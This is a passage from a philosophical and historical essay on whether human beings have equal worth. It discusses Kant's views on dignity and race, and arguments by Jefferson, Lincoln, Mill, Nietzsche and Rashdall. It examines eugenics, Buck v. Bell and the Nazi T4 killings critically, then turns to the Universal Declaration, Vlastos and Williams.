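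Another reply is that if the worth of persons has no measure, they are not equal in worth either, because "equal" is a comparison, just as "greater" is. Kantians can answer that by equality they mean that the same moral rules protect everyone. The critic can then drop the word "worth" and ask how strongly the rules protect each person, and whether one person's protection gives way sooner than another's. These questions make sense even if worth can't be measured. Sepúlveda, for example, concluded that Spaniards could make war on Indians, and his argument didn't require a numerical measure of worth. The claim that dignity has no equivalent therefore supports equality less than it first appears to, and the Kantian case rests mostly on the argument that rational nature is an end in itself.

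Critics can question that argument too. Even if reason gives other things their worth, it may not have unconditional worth itself, just as a judge who awards prizes need not deserve one. Some people also reason better than others, a difficulty philosophers have discussed at length since 1999. Kantians still have to choose between people, too. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, most of us think it should go to the five. A Kantian can say that each swimmer has a claim to rescue, and that a crew who ignored the extra four would treat them as if they made no difference. This is a reason to consider the number of people without adding up their worth, although a critic may find the distinction slight.

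### Whether a person can lose dignity

Kant's remarks about bad people are hard to reconcile. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he writes that we may not refuse all respect even to a vicious man, because he is a human being, though his deeds make him unworthy of it. Kant therefore rejects punishments that disgrace humanity itself, such as cutting off a man's nose and ears. But in the same book he writes that a liar throws away his dignity, and that someone who makes himself a worm cannot complain if people step on him. He went further in his lectures, and Aaron Bunch, in *Throwing Oneself Away* (*Kantian Review*, 2014), points out how often Kant claimed that people can degrade themselves into things, so that others may treat them as they please. Bunch argues that we should reconsider what respect for humanity requires in light of these claims, rather than simply dismiss them.

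The *Groundwork* contains a similar conflict. Fasoro observes in *'True dignity' and 'respect-worthiness'* that Kant attributes dignity to humanity insofar as it is *capable* of morality, but also to a person insofar as he *fulfils* all his duties. Most interpreters prefer the first statement, which gives dignity to good and bad people alike.

Hay thinks Kant was describing two kinds of value. In her view, people are ends in themselves because they can set and pursue ends, and this entitles them to respect whatever they do, but they have dignity, an unconditional and incomparable worth, only insofar as they act morally. Her example is Tralala, a character in Hubert Selby's *Last Exit to Brooklyn*. Tralala robs drunken soldiers, spits on a man whom her friends have beaten nearly to death, and ruins her own life. At the end of the story, a gang of men rape her. Hay believes Tralala has lost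 something of great value, but that nothing she could have done would justify what the men do to her.

Hay also points to a problem about self-respect. Kant held that we have a duty to ourselves not to degrade our rational nature. If degrading it destroyed the worth on which the duty depends, anyone who broke the duty badly enough would be free of it, and would do no further wrong by degrading themselves more. So whatever makes us owe ourselves respect must remain even when we fail to show it.

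Fasoro starts from a similar distinction and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He holds that everyone has an "entitled dignity" because everyone is capable of morality, but that only those who obey the moral law have "true dignity" and are worthy of respect. He compares this to a student who is admitted to a university through affirmative action and must then prove worthy of the place or face expulsion. He also quotes a lecture in which Kant says that all men are equal but that the morally good man has an inner worth "superior to the rest".

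The passage about the vicious man is strong evidence against Fasoro, because Kant says there that we owe the man respect even though he is unworthy of it. Kant also thought that nobody can be sure of ever having acted purely from duty. If respect depended on acting from duty, we could never tell whom to respect, whereas a university can check a student's exam results.

Hay's reading fits the passage much better. But "dignity" in her sense is close to merit, which is narrower than what most people who invoke Kant mean by the word. Inherent worth is closer to what she calls being an end in itself. On her reading, the good man in Kant's lecture is superior in merit, but this does not permit anyone to treat the rest of us worse.

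Kant also made an exception for convicts. Ramsauer (2023), in *Kant's Racism as a Philosophical Problem*, quotes Kant's statement that everyone in a state has at least the dignity of a citizen, except a person who has lost it by his own crime and become "a mere tool of another's choice". Lu-Adler (2022), in *Kant and Slavery*, emphasises that Kant is talking here about people *in a state*, so this dignity is civic. Kant also gives the convict protections that Locke's captive lacks. He says that the convict's owner may not take his life or limbs, and that a criminal's innate personality forbids others to treat him merely as a means. It is hard to see how someone can be a mere tool without others treating him merely as a means. The most coherent reading of these passages is that the convict loses a legal standing but keeps a moral one.

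### Kant on race

While he was writing his main works on ethics, Kant also ranked the human races. In an essay of 1788, discussed in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race* (Kleingeld 2007), he put Native Americans at the bottom and Africans just above them. In a footnote he cited with approval an argument against freeing black slaves, which held that they would not be good labourers unless forced to work. According to Lu-Adler, Kant knew that its author, the merchant James Tobin, was in a public dispute with the abolitionist James Ramsay. In notes for his lectures, Kant wrote that Native Americans and Africans could not govern themselves and served only as slaves. He had access to better information, since Georg Forster, who had sailed around the world with Captain Cook, had criticised Kant's theory of race in print two years before the essay appeared.

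The philosopher Charles Mills argues in *Kant and Race, Redux* (2014) that Kant did not think all biological humans were persons. On this reading, Kant regarded people of other races as "sub-persons", to whom his moral principles did not fully apply. If Kant had believed both that everyone is an end in itself and that some races could be enslaved, Mills says, the contradiction would have been obvious to anybody "of the most minimal intelligence". He finds it more plausible that Kant never meant his principle to include everyone.

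This reading is less charitable to Kant than it sounds, and intelligent people often hold contradictory beliefs, especially when the beliefs are convenient. Kleingeld objects that Kant ascribes personality to human beings because they are rational, and always insisted that all races were human. She concludes that he was an inconsistent universalist.

McNulty (2025), in *Race, Culture, and the Horizons of Agency*, defends Mills by separating two senses of "human". The first is biological. Kant counted people as members of one species if they could have fertile children together, which doesn't imply that they can reason. The second is moral, and requires the capacity to set ends. Kant evidently thought a biological human could lack this capacity, since he described the most severe mental disabilities, such as those then common in the Swiss region of Valais, as an "absence of soul". Kant also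 claimed that Native Americans had no culture and that Africans had only the culture of servants. By culture he meant a developed ability to achieve one's ends, whatever they are. McNulty infers that Kant believed neither group could set ends of their own and that both therefore had no moral worth.

McNulty's distinction answers Kleingeld's point about species well, but his inference about culture is weaker. Even if people must be able to set ends before they can acquire culture, people without culture may still set ends. A child who can't tie her shoes, for example, may badly want to. McNulty supports the inference with passages in which Kant describes both groups as listless and in need of direction, including the footnote on Tobin. But Tobin complained that freed slaves abandoned the trades they had been forced to practise and became pedlars, innkeepers, fishermen and hunters. People who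 leave one occupation for another are setting ends, even if Kant thought little of the ends they chose.

If Mills and McNulty are right, removing Kant's insults from his books would not make his theory egalitarian, because the meaning of "person" would also have to change. We can repair the theory by applying its principle to everyone who can set ends and rejecting Kant's false beliefs about who can. But the theory would still share a weakness with Aristotle's. When worth depends on a capacity, anyone who wants to exclude a group can deny that its members have it, and the principle alone is not enough to refute that denial.

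Kleingeld's reading leaves the principle intact, but she thinks Kant's racism affected which injustices he noticed and which intermediate rules he wrote. In the 1780s his political theory had no rules to protect the inhabitants of other continents from European states. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he added a "cosmopolitan right" that governs how states deal with foreigners, and he condemned Europeans for treating inhabited countries as if they belonged to nobody. By 1797 he required settlers to make contracts with the inhabitants of any land they wanted to use, without taking advantage of their ignorance. He also wrote that everyone is born free. Kleingeld finds no racial ranking in anything he first published in the 1790s, though a lecture course of 1792 still contains one. She concludes that he gave up the ranking between that course and 1795, probably while working out his political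 theory.

Lu-Adler denies that Kant ever became a racial egalitarian. The *Metaphysics of Morals* argues against slavery on the ground that a contract to become a slave contradicts itself, because only a person can make a contract and the slave would cease to be one. This argument concerns contracts, which Africans on slave ships had not signed. Elsewhere in the book, Kant lists black slaves on the coast of Guinea among examples of traded goods, without commenting on the practice. His essays on race were reprinted until 1799 with the insults unchanged. Lu-Adler suggests that Kant objected to the slave trade in the 1790s mainly because rivalry over it made peace in Europe less likely.

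Kleingeld has the better case on conquest. A rule against exploiting the ignorance of people in other countries looks like concern for those people, and would be a roundabout way to protect the peace of Europe. But someone can oppose conquest, or even slavery, and still rank peoples by ability. Las Casas argued that nobody may force even a dull-witted people to submit. Kant may likewise have decided that Europeans had no right to rule Africans while still believing that Africans were less capable. His later silence about the ranking is some evidence that he had abandoned it, but the reprints make it weaker evidence than Kleingeld needs.

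Ramsauer thinks that both sides have overestimated the contradiction. Kant's claim that all human beings are ends in themselves is logically compatible with his claim that some races have fewer talents. Kant also gave women equal moral status but denied them equal political rights. Ramsauer reads the note about serving only as slaves as a claim about people's abilities, which leaves open whether anyone may enslave them. If Ramsauer is right, the fault lies in Kant's principle, which is so abstract that even a thorough racist can accept it.

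This reading of the note is strained, because Kant also cited Tobin with approval during a dispute over whether to free slaves, and an argument against freeing people concerns more than their abilities. But Ramsauer's larger point doesn't depend on the note. Kant's principle forbids using people as mere tools, which is enough to condemn slavery but not to settle who should vote, hold office or go to university. A ranking of people can do great harm in those matters without enslaving anyone. To derive equal political rights from equal dignity, a Kantian needs further premises about what respect for a person requires in politics.

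In *Moral Equality and Natural Inferiority*, Thomas (2005) accepts that Kant's principle covers everyone, but asks whether people could give equal moral respect to a group they believed to be vastly less intelligent. Thomas thinks this would be far harder than philosophers suppose, perhaps so hard that we should blame people less for failing. Kant's own conduct illustrates the problem. In 1764 he reported a black carpenter's criticism of white men and dismissed it as stupid on the ground that the man was black from head to foot.

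## Rankings of people put into law and policy, 1800 to 1945

Defenders of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States often argued from the supposed inferiority of black people, as Kant had in his footnote. Their opponents could deny the inferiority or argue that, even if it were real, it would give nobody the right to own anyone. Thomas Jefferson and Abraham Lincoln both made the second argument.

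### Talent and the right to own people

In the 1780s Thomas Jefferson published doubts about the intelligence of black people. In 1808 Henri Grégoire, a French bishop and abolitionist, sent Jefferson a book he had written about black authors. Jefferson replied in February 1809 (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*) that he would be glad to see his doubts refuted, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights." He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of anyone else's person or property.

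Jefferson was less gracious in private. In October, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, he called his reply to Grégoire "a very soft answer" and complained that the bishop believed every story he heard. He also disparaged the mind of Benjamin Banneker, a black astronomer who calculated almanacs. Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. The argument was meant to work even for a reader who shared his doubts, so his insincerity doesn't weaken it.

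The argument's main weakness is its use of Newton as the example. Newton was cleverer than people who could run their own lives, but Aristotle's natural slave is someone who cannot deliberate at all. A believer in natural slavery can therefore agree that Newton had no right to own anyone and still say that people who cannot deliberate need a master.

Lincoln's version, in *Notes Regarding Slavery*, is more general. The notes are undated, and his editors tentatively place them in July 1854. Lincoln supposes that A can prove his right to enslave B, and asks why B may not "snatch the same argument" to prove his own right to enslave A. The reasoning has four steps.

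1. Suppose A may enslave B because A has more of some quality than B has.
2. If that is a good reason for A, it is a good reason for anyone who has more of the quality than somebody else.
3. Someone has more of the quality than A.
4. That person may therefore enslave A.

A will not accept the last step, so he has to find another reason for owning B. Lincoln tests two, skin color and intelligence. If the lighter man may enslave the darker, A must be a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin. A rule based on intelligence would likewise make him a slave to the first man he meets with a better mind. Lincoln then considers a defender who gives up on ranking and says that A may enslave B because it is in A's interest. This is worse for A, because B could then enslave him whenever it was in B's interest, without being superior to him in anything.

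The argument works against any ranking in which people have more or less of something and the person doing the ranking is not at the top. Most of what slaveholders said about intelligence relied on a ranking of this kind. A slaveholder could avoid the point about skin by saying that "white" refers to descent, not shade, so nobody is whiter than he is. But he would then have to explain why descent matters. If he answered that white people are more intelligent on average, he would have to accept that any nation with a higher average could enslave his own.

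Lincoln's argument does not refute every ranking of people. Aristotle's ranking depends on whether a man can deliberate, so a man who can would not have to accept enslavement by someone who deliberates better. The argument also fails against someone willing to be enslaved by his own superiors. And because it concerns only the right to enslave, it does not refute a person who thinks that everyone's interests count in proportion to their intelligence and accepts that Newton's counted for more than his own.

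Lincoln raises a different objection in another undated page, *Fragment of a Speech on Slavery*. He remarks that people have written volume upon volume to prove slavery a good thing, yet no one has ever wished to enjoy its benefits by becoming a slave. He adds that earlier governments shut men out on the grounds that they were too ignorant and vicious to take part, and replies, "by your system, you would always keep them ignorant, and vicious". He is questioning the motives of those who rank others and pointing out that they have helped to create the evidence they rely on.

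### Mill's objection and Mill's exception

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill developed both points. In 1849 the historian Thomas Carlyle had written that freed black people in the West Indies should have to work for whites, who he said were born wiser. In *The Negro Question* (1850), Mill accused Carlyle of "the vulgar error" of tracing every difference between people to a difference in their nature. If one of two trees from the same stock grows taller, Mill argued, the reason may be soil, lightning or hungry animals, or the taller tree may have grown first and shaded the other. He wrote that people interfere with one another's growth far more than trees do, because the strong have almost always used their strength to keep others weak. He added that even if whites were born far more intelligent, they would have no right to subdue black people by force and leave them the hard work.

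Nine years later, in *On Liberty*, Mill gave an explanation of why such errors last. He wrote that wherever one class dominates, much of the country's morality comes from that class's interests and its feeling of superiority. His examples include planters and their slaves, nobles and commoners, and men and women.

Together these remarks form an objection from error and self-interest. The people who rank others have usually benefited from the ranking, controlled the conditions in which the lower group lived, and judged the evidence themselves. Their confidence therefore counts for very little, and they need evidence that they neither produced nor selected. The objection does not prove any ranking false, since people can be right about things that benefit them.

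John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for his own good. Mill makes exceptions for children and for "backward states of society", whose whole population he likens to children not yet of age. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he writes, provided that the ruler aims to improve them and succeeds. The exception ends once a people can improve through free and equal discussion. Mill had recently retired after thirty-five years at the East India Company, which had ruled much of India.

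Mill ranks societies here by their stage of development, but he does not say that barbarians count for less. His despot must rule for their benefit, so their weight in the rescuer's sum could still be 1. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, Mill holds that barbarians have no rights as a nation, except to treatment that will fit them to become one, but that "the universal rules of morality between man and man" still protect them. He allowed force only for the good of those who had to obey, so he could defend the empire and still condemn Carlyle, who wanted black people to work for the benefit of whites.

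Mill adds to the ranking a claim that the people ranked lower will live better under someone else's direction. This is a factual claim, and much of the evidence is against it. Mill says barbarians would be lucky to find a despot like Akbar, the sixteenth-century Mughal emperor. But Akbar built a hall where Muslim, Hindu, Christian and other scholars debated religion in front of him, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that his subjects could not yet learn from discussion. Mill's exception also covers whole societies, so an Indian lawyer who could argue with Mill as an equal would have to obey a despot because of what Mill thought of the lawyer's neighbours. And Britain, the ascendant class in India, judged whether India was ready for liberty.

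### Sacrificing the many to the few

Friedrich Nietzsche ranks people by worth in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886). He writes that aristocratic societies, which believe in "differences of worth among human beings" and need slavery "in some form or other", have produced every improvement of the human type. He argues that a ruling caste that constantly looks down on others acquires a feeling of distance, and that some of its members come to want the same distance within themselves, between what they are and something higher. In his view, a healthy aristocracy therefore thinks that society exists as a scaffolding for the aristocracy, rather than that the aristocracy exists to serve society. It accepts "with a good conscience" that a great many people must become slaves and instruments for its sake. Nietzsche compares such aristocrats to a climbing plant in Java that uses an oak tree to reach the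 sunlight.

Even if this history were accurate, it would show only that aristocratic societies had both slaves and great achievements. It would not show that the achievements needed slaves or that they justified slavery. Nietzsche answers the doubt about justification by saying that noble people create values and do not look for anyone's approval. A ranking of this kind depends entirely on who makes it. Lincoln's argument does not refute it, because a noble who met someone stronger could accept defeat without feeling wronged. But if the ranking rests only on the nobles' own valuation, those at the bottom have no reason to accept it and no duty to obey, and Nietzsche could not call them unjust for fighting back.

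He also turns the objection from self-interest against belief in equality. In his account of "slave-morality", the weak praise sympathy, patience and humility because these qualities make their own lives easier, and belief in equality might have the same origin. This is a fair point, and it shows that we cannot settle the matter just by asking who benefits from a belief. But wrongly treating an equal as an instrument may ruin or end a life, which is a greater harm than the advantages someone gives up by wrongly treating an inferior as an equal.

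Hastings Rashdall, an Anglican clergyman who taught philosophy at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907). He judged acts by the total good they produce and ranked knowledge and culture above comfort. Standpoint's *Human rights*, James Mumford's review of a book by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reports Rashdall's view that society should serve the few who are capable of the "highest intellectual cultivation", whom he identified with the "higher races". He concluded that the lower well-being of "countless Chinamen or negroes", and perhaps their existence, must give way so that a much smaller number of white men could have a higher life.

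Rashdall's stated principle ranks lives rather than people, since it counts each person's good as much as the *like* good of anyone else. In the rescuer's choice, he could leave B's weight at 1 and deny that B has 10 units to gain. Waldron reads him as going further. According to Standpoint, Waldron takes Rashdall to see a difference in kind between races, as large as the difference between humans and animals, and to think the races he considered lower were not even worth civilising. Waldron devoted the first of a series of lectures on equality to Rashdall because, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Lecture one* (2024), his "philosophical racism" is a clear picture of what basic equality has to deny.

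Ranking only lives did not make Rashdall's conclusion milder, but it does make it easier to test. Suppose a policy takes 10 units of good from each of a thousand people and benefits ten others. The losses total 10,000 units, so the policy does more good than harm only if those ten gain more than 1,000 units each on average, over a hundred times what each loser gave up. Rashdall gives no reason to believe that a higher life brings that much. His standard also fails to pick out the people he favours, since most white men in 1907 had no more chance of the highest intellectual cultivation than most Chinese men, and many Chinese scholars were highly cultivated. Lincoln's argument applies here as well. If cultivation decides who may be sacrificed, an Oxford tutor may be sacrificed for someone more cultivated.

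### Buck v. Bell

Legislators took their rankings of people mostly from eugenics, a word the English scientist Francis Galton coined in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by influencing who has children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. Virginia's 1924 law let the heads of state institutions sterilize inmates with supposedly hereditary insanity or "feeble-mindedness". Doctors applied the latter label to people ranging from those with severe disabilities to girls who had become pregnant outside marriage.

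Officials wanted the courts to approve the law before they relied on it, and they chose Carrie Buck as the test case. She was eighteen and had a baby daughter, Vivian. Buck and her mother both lived in the state's Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded. The United States Supreme Court ruled against her, eight to one, in May 1927. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion, which is only a few paragraphs long.

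Holmes found the law's procedure adequate because it gave inmates notice, a hearing and a right of appeal. He then asked whether the state could sterilize anyone without consent. He argued that the public welfare sometimes requires the best citizens to give their lives, as in war, so it would be strange if the state could not ask for a smaller sacrifice from people who "already sap the strength of the State". Sterilizing them, he said, would save society from having to execute their children for crimes or let them starve. He cited a 1905 decision upholding compulsory vaccination and said its principle was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. "Three generations of imbeciles are enough", he concluded. Buck's lawyer had objected that the law applied only to people in institutions. Holmes replied that a law does enough if it does what it can, and that discharging sterilized inmates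 would make room for others.

Holmes's argument rests mainly on the comparison with soldiers. He had been one himself, and was wounded three times in the Civil War. But if the power to conscript includes every lesser power, the state could sterilize anyone. To justify sterilizing Carrie Buck in particular, Holmes has to assume that a sacrifice the state may ask of the best people is one it may *more easily* ask of the worst. This assumption ranks people, though strictly speaking by usefulness, and a person who is no use to the state can have the same inherent worth as a general. The comparison is also poor because a country does not usually justify conscription by calling the conscripts a burden. Vaccination is a poor comparison too, because it protects the person vaccinated, and the man in the 1905 case had faced only a five-dollar fine.

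Holmes also relied on claims that turned out to be false. The legal historian Paul Lombardo examined the records in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (2008). Carrie Buck's teachers had promoted her normally until her foster parents took her out of school to do housework. Her foster parents had her committed to the Colony once she was pregnant. She said that her foster mother's nephew had raped her. The evidence about Vivian, then less than a year old, came largely from a social worker who thought there was something "not quite normal" about her look. Vivian later made her school's honour roll, and died of an illness at eight. Harry Laughlin, the eugenicist who had written the model for Virginia's law, assessed the Bucks without meeting them and said they belonged to a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class".

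The hearings that had satisfied Holmes were little more than a formality, because the people running them already agreed that Buck should be sterilized. Her lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a former director of the Colony and a friend of the man who drafted the law. He called no witnesses on her behalf.

The Colony's superintendent, John Bell, sterilized Buck in October 1927. Virginia went on to sterilize about 8,000 people, and American states together sterilized more than 60,000. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled the decision.

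### "Life unworthy of life"

Holmes assumed that the state would let Buck live. In 1920 two eminent German professors, the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche, published a short book on whether the law should permit doctors to kill some patients. Its title translates as *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Life*. Binding, who wrote the legal part, died shortly before it appeared.

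Binding begins with suicide, arguing that because the law does not punish it, the law already leaves each person to decide about his own life. He also argues that a doctor who gives a dying patient a painless death in place of an agonising one does nothing unlawful, because the doctor changes only the manner of a death that has already begun. Binding then claims that some human lives have permanently lost all value, both for the people who live them and for society, and he names three groups.

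The first group consists of people with fatal illnesses or wounds who understand their condition and urgently want to die. The second consists of the "incurably idiotic", either from birth or from brain disease. The third consists of people of sound mind whom an injury has made unconscious, and who would be in terrible misery if they woke.

His case for killing the second group is the book's central argument. He writes that these people want neither to live nor to die, so they cannot consent to being killed, but killing them would not break any will to live. In his view, their lives have no purpose, though these people do not find them unbearable, and they are a heavy burden on their families and the state. He sees no legal, social, moral or religious reason to forbid killing them.

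Binding changes the meaning of "without value to its owner" between his first group and his second. When a man in agony begs to die, his life has lost its value to him because he judges death to be better. A severely disabled man who makes no such judgment may still enjoy his food, the sun and the voice of someone he knows, and his life then has value to him even if he has never thought about whether it does. His having no opinion gives no reason to kill him for his own sake, so Binding brings in the burden on society. But plenty of people who very much want to live are burdens, and Binding insists that the law must respect the will to live of even the sickest and most useless person. Whether a patient may be killed therefore depends on whether he has such a will. Officials would decide this, and the patient might be unable to tell them.

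Hoche goes further and calls the second group "mentally dead". He says they have no consciousness of themselves, and so no claim to life. In his view they do not suffer, so pity for them is a mistake. He also calls them "ballast existences". From a survey of German institutions, he calculated that the care of each person cost an average of 1,300 marks a year. He estimated their number at 20,000 to 30,000, which comes to 26 to 39 million marks a year. He compares Germany after its defeat to a difficult expedition that has no room for members who cannot do their share.

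This is close to a pure zero-worth view, and Binding's safeguards are consistent with it. The patient, a doctor or the relatives would apply to a state board of two doctors and a lawyer, all of whom would have to agree before anyone could kill the patient. The death would have to be painless. A mother who still loved her child could veto the killing if she looked after the child herself or paid for the care. The veto protects the mother's feelings and lapses if she stops providing, so the doctor owes the child nothing and must spare the child only for the mother's sake. Binding admits that the board might make mistakes. Even though its purpose is to avoid them, he replies that humanity loses so many members through error that one more or less hardly matters.

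### Sterilization and murder in Germany

The National Socialist government passed its sterilization law in July 1933, within six months of taking power. The law covered nine conditions, including "congenital feeble-mindedness", schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary deafness and severe alcoholism. Special courts, each with a judge and two doctors, decided the cases and could order the use of force. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that doctors sterilized about 400,000 people under the law. It came from eugenics and owed little to Binding and Hoche, who had hardly mentioned heredity. Its drafters knew the American statutes well, and in 1936 Heidelberg University gave Laughlin an honorary degree.

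The killings began in 1939 with disabled children, and doctors and nurses murdered at least 10,000 of them. That autumn Hitler signed an authorisation for doctors to grant a "mercy death" to incurable patients, and backdated it to 1 September, the first day of the war. The office that ran the programme for adults was at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, which is why historians call it T4. Institutions filled in a form on each patient's diagnosis, length of stay and ability to work. Medical reviewers marked a decision on each form, usually without seeing the patient, and buses took those selected to one of six centres with gas chambers. By T4's own count, its staff gassed 70,273 people between January 1940 and August 1941. Hitler then halted the gassings after protests, including a sermon by Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation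 and overdoses until the end of the war. The museum estimates that the programme as a whole killed 250,000 people.

T4 ignored every one of Binding's safeguards. Nobody applied on the patient's behalf, and the families received false death certificates. Staff killed patients who understood what was happening and fought against it. The organisers drafted a law to regulate the killings, but Hitler would not issue one. T4 did share with the book the idea of a life unworthy of life, and the financial accounting. In 1945 American investigators found statistics at Hartheim, the killing centre near Linz, showing how much bread, meat and money the state would save over ten years because 70,273 people were dead. The total came to about 885 million Reichsmarks.

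Historians are cautious about saying that Binding and Hoche's book caused the murders. The killings began nineteen years after it was published, and in 1935 an official commission on criminal law, under Hitler's minister of justice, rejected legalising the destruction of "life unworthy of life". Michael Burleigh, in *Death and Deliverance* (1994), places the killings in a longer history of overcrowded asylums and shrinking budgets. Henry Friedlander, in *The Origins of Nazi Genocide* (1995), gives more importance to the belief in hereditary inequality, which he sees behind the sterilizations, T4 and the murder of the Jews and Roma. Some of the doctors tried after the war cited Binding and Hoche, but they had good reason to look for respectable predecessors because they were accused of murder.

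The evidence of influence is firmer for a survey by Ewald Meltzer, an asylum director in Saxony who disagreed with Binding and Hoche. In 1920 he asked the parents of his young patients whether they would agree to a painless end to their child's life. Of the 162 who answered, 119 said yes. Some added that they would prefer to be told that the child had died of an illness. In 1939 Hitler's doctor, Theodor Morell, used Meltzer's results in a memorandum on killing disabled patients, and the killing programme's false death certificates followed the parents' suggestion. Hoche, who lived until 1943, reportedly condemned the programme in private after it killed one of his relatives.

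## Equal worth declared and argued for, 1945 to 1983

On 10 December 1948, three years after American investigators found the accounts at Hartheim, the United Nations General Assembly declared that all human beings are equal in dignity. Forty-eight states voted for the declaration, eight abstained and none voted against. The delegates did not explain why people are equal, and over the next thirty-five years philosophers proposed several answers.

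### The Universal Declaration

The preamble to the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) attributes "inherent dignity" and equal, inalienable rights to every member of the human family. Article 1 adds that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, have reason and conscience, and should treat one another as brothers. The Declaration thus affirms both claims that egalitarians need, that everyone has worth and that everyone has the same worth. It also refers to human beings, not persons, so nobody has to pass a test of reason to be included.

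Later articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights conflict with many of the practices that earlier rankings of human worth had supported. Article 4 bans slavery, and Article 16 gives men and women of full age the right to found a family, which is hard to reconcile with compulsory sterilization. But the Declaration was not a treaty, and American states went on sterilizing people into the 1970s.

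The text contains very little argument. The preamble states that recognising equal dignity is the foundation of freedom, justice and peace, and that contempt for human rights has led to "barbarous acts". Both are reasons to want people to believe in equal dignity, but they do not show that the belief is true. Hobbes's argument from peace had the same limitation.

The barbarous acts are better evidence than this suggests. Most of us are more certain that it was wrong to gas hospital patients than we are of any theory of worth, so we have good reason to reject a theory that permits it. But this counts mainly against the view that some humans have no worth, because someone who thought the patients' lives counted nine-tenths as much as others could also have condemned the killings.

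Although reason and conscience look more like a ground for equality, newborn babies have neither, and Article 1 does not say that people are equal *because* they have them. The drafters left God and nature out of the article because they could not agree about either. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who contributed to a UNESCO inquiry into the basis of human rights, repeated a remark that the participants agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

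### Merit and worth

In *Justice and Equality* (1962), Gregory Vlastos, a scholar of Greek philosophy, imagines a visitor from Mars whose society treats people strictly according to merit. The Martian understands why we give prizes to good pianists and promotions to good engineers, but not why a lazy and dishonest man has the same basic rights as an admirable one. Vlastos answers that we grade people's merit but not their worth, and that these rights depend on worth.

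Vlastos thinks we already make this distinction in ordinary life. If we see a stranger drowning, we don't look into his character before helping him. A parent whose affection rises and falls with a child's achievements does not really love the child. If I value someone only for a skill, anyone else with the same skill would do just as well, so I am not valuing him as an individual. This resembles Kant's distinction between price and dignity, but Vlastos explains it through familiar attitudes, without a theory of the rational will. He adds that the moral community, unlike a club, does not expel members for bad behaviour. We may punish a cruel man, but his cruelty does not entitle us to be cruel to him.

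Given this distinction, one can object that many earlier rankings confuse merit with worth. Carlyle claimed that white people were born wiser and concluded that black people should have to work for them. Laughlin called Carrie Buck's family shiftless, ignorant and worthless in a single phrase. Both men inferred from a supposed difference in ability or conduct that some people matter less, and neither defended the inference. It needs a defense because a broken leg hurts a poor worker, or even a wicked man, as much as it hurts anyone else.

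The objection works well against people who take that step without noticing, but not against someone who takes it deliberately and gives reasons. Aristotle argued that the ability to deliberate determines who should rule, and Nietzsche thought that a noble person's qualities gave him a higher worth. The Martian could accept that people on Earth distinguish merit from worth, and then ask whether they should. Vlastos's examples show how deeply most of us are committed to the distinction, which is some evidence for it, but someone who believes in ranking people's worth will say that our habits are mistaken.

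For Vlastos, equal worth means that one person's well-being and freedom are as valuable as another's. In a passage on well-being quoted by the philosopher John Kekes, Vlastos claims that an enjoyment has the same intrinsic value whoever has it, in all cases where people "are capable of enjoying the same goods". Rashdall could have accepted the principle with that condition, because he denied that most people were capable of the highest goods. To avoid Rashdall's conclusion, Vlastos needs either the factual claim that people can enjoy much the same things, or a right to freedom that doesn't depend on how much they enjoy.

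Vlastos also uses the Martian to explain why equal worth can require unequal spending. Suppose a gang sends a New Yorker a credible death threat, and the city assigns several police officers to guard him for a few weeks. Guarding him costs 1,000 dollars a week, while the city spends 10 dollars a week protecting anyone else. The Martian infers that New Yorkers consider this man a hundred times more important than his neighbours. Vlastos replies that the city is spending more on him because his right to security is equal to theirs. Even with the extra protection, he is probably still in more danger than they are.

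If a city spent 10 dollars on protecting each person, most people would be fairly safe, but a man whose life had been threatened would be left to be murdered. So we can't tell whether a city treats people as equals just by comparing what it spends on them. The same reasoning supports spending more on a pupil who needs a sign-language interpreter than on her classmates. It does not require unlimited spending on one person, because everyone else's security matters too.

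### The human point of view

The British philosopher Bernard Williams published *The Idea of Equality* in the same year. The essay now appears in his *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Williams begins by observing that "people are equal" is false if it means that they are equally strong, clever or virtuous, and seems to achieve nothing if it means only that they are all human, since nobody disagrees with that. He then tries to show how much follows from the weaker claim.

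He thinks it is a useful reminder. Human beings can feel pain, and they love others and suffer when they lose them. They also want to pursue their own purposes instead of being instruments of someone else's will. Societies often notice these things in some groups and overlook them in others.

An opponent might admit that black people feel pain but hold, as a moral principle, that *their* pain makes no claim on anyone. Williams compares this to the whim of a tyrant who decides to execute everyone whose name contains three Rs, and denies that it is a special sort of moral principle. He also points out that racists rarely argue this way. They say that the people they mistreat are stupid, insensitive or irresponsible, which suggests that even they don't think colour alone is a reason. Those claims can be tested against evidence. Hoche's case, for instance, depended partly on a claim about the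 minds of the patients he called mentally dead, who he insisted did not suffer.

Williams's reply is convincing about skin colour, but intelligence is harder to dismiss because it can be relevant to how we should treat someone, as it is when we choose a surgeon. We need a separate argument to show that it doesn't affect how much a person's pain matters.

Williams also considers whether people are equal in something more admirable, such as the capacity for moral goodness. He understands the appeal, since it seems outrageous that the highest moral worth should depend on natural gifts that people receive by luck. Kant avoided this result by placing the rational will outside the observable world. On his view, a person's abilities have no bearing on whether they have such a will, so no difference in ability can make one person's will better than another's. Williams thinks this consistency does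 not justify the metaphysics it requires. He considers Kant's view just as metaphysical as the Christian belief that we are all equally children of God.

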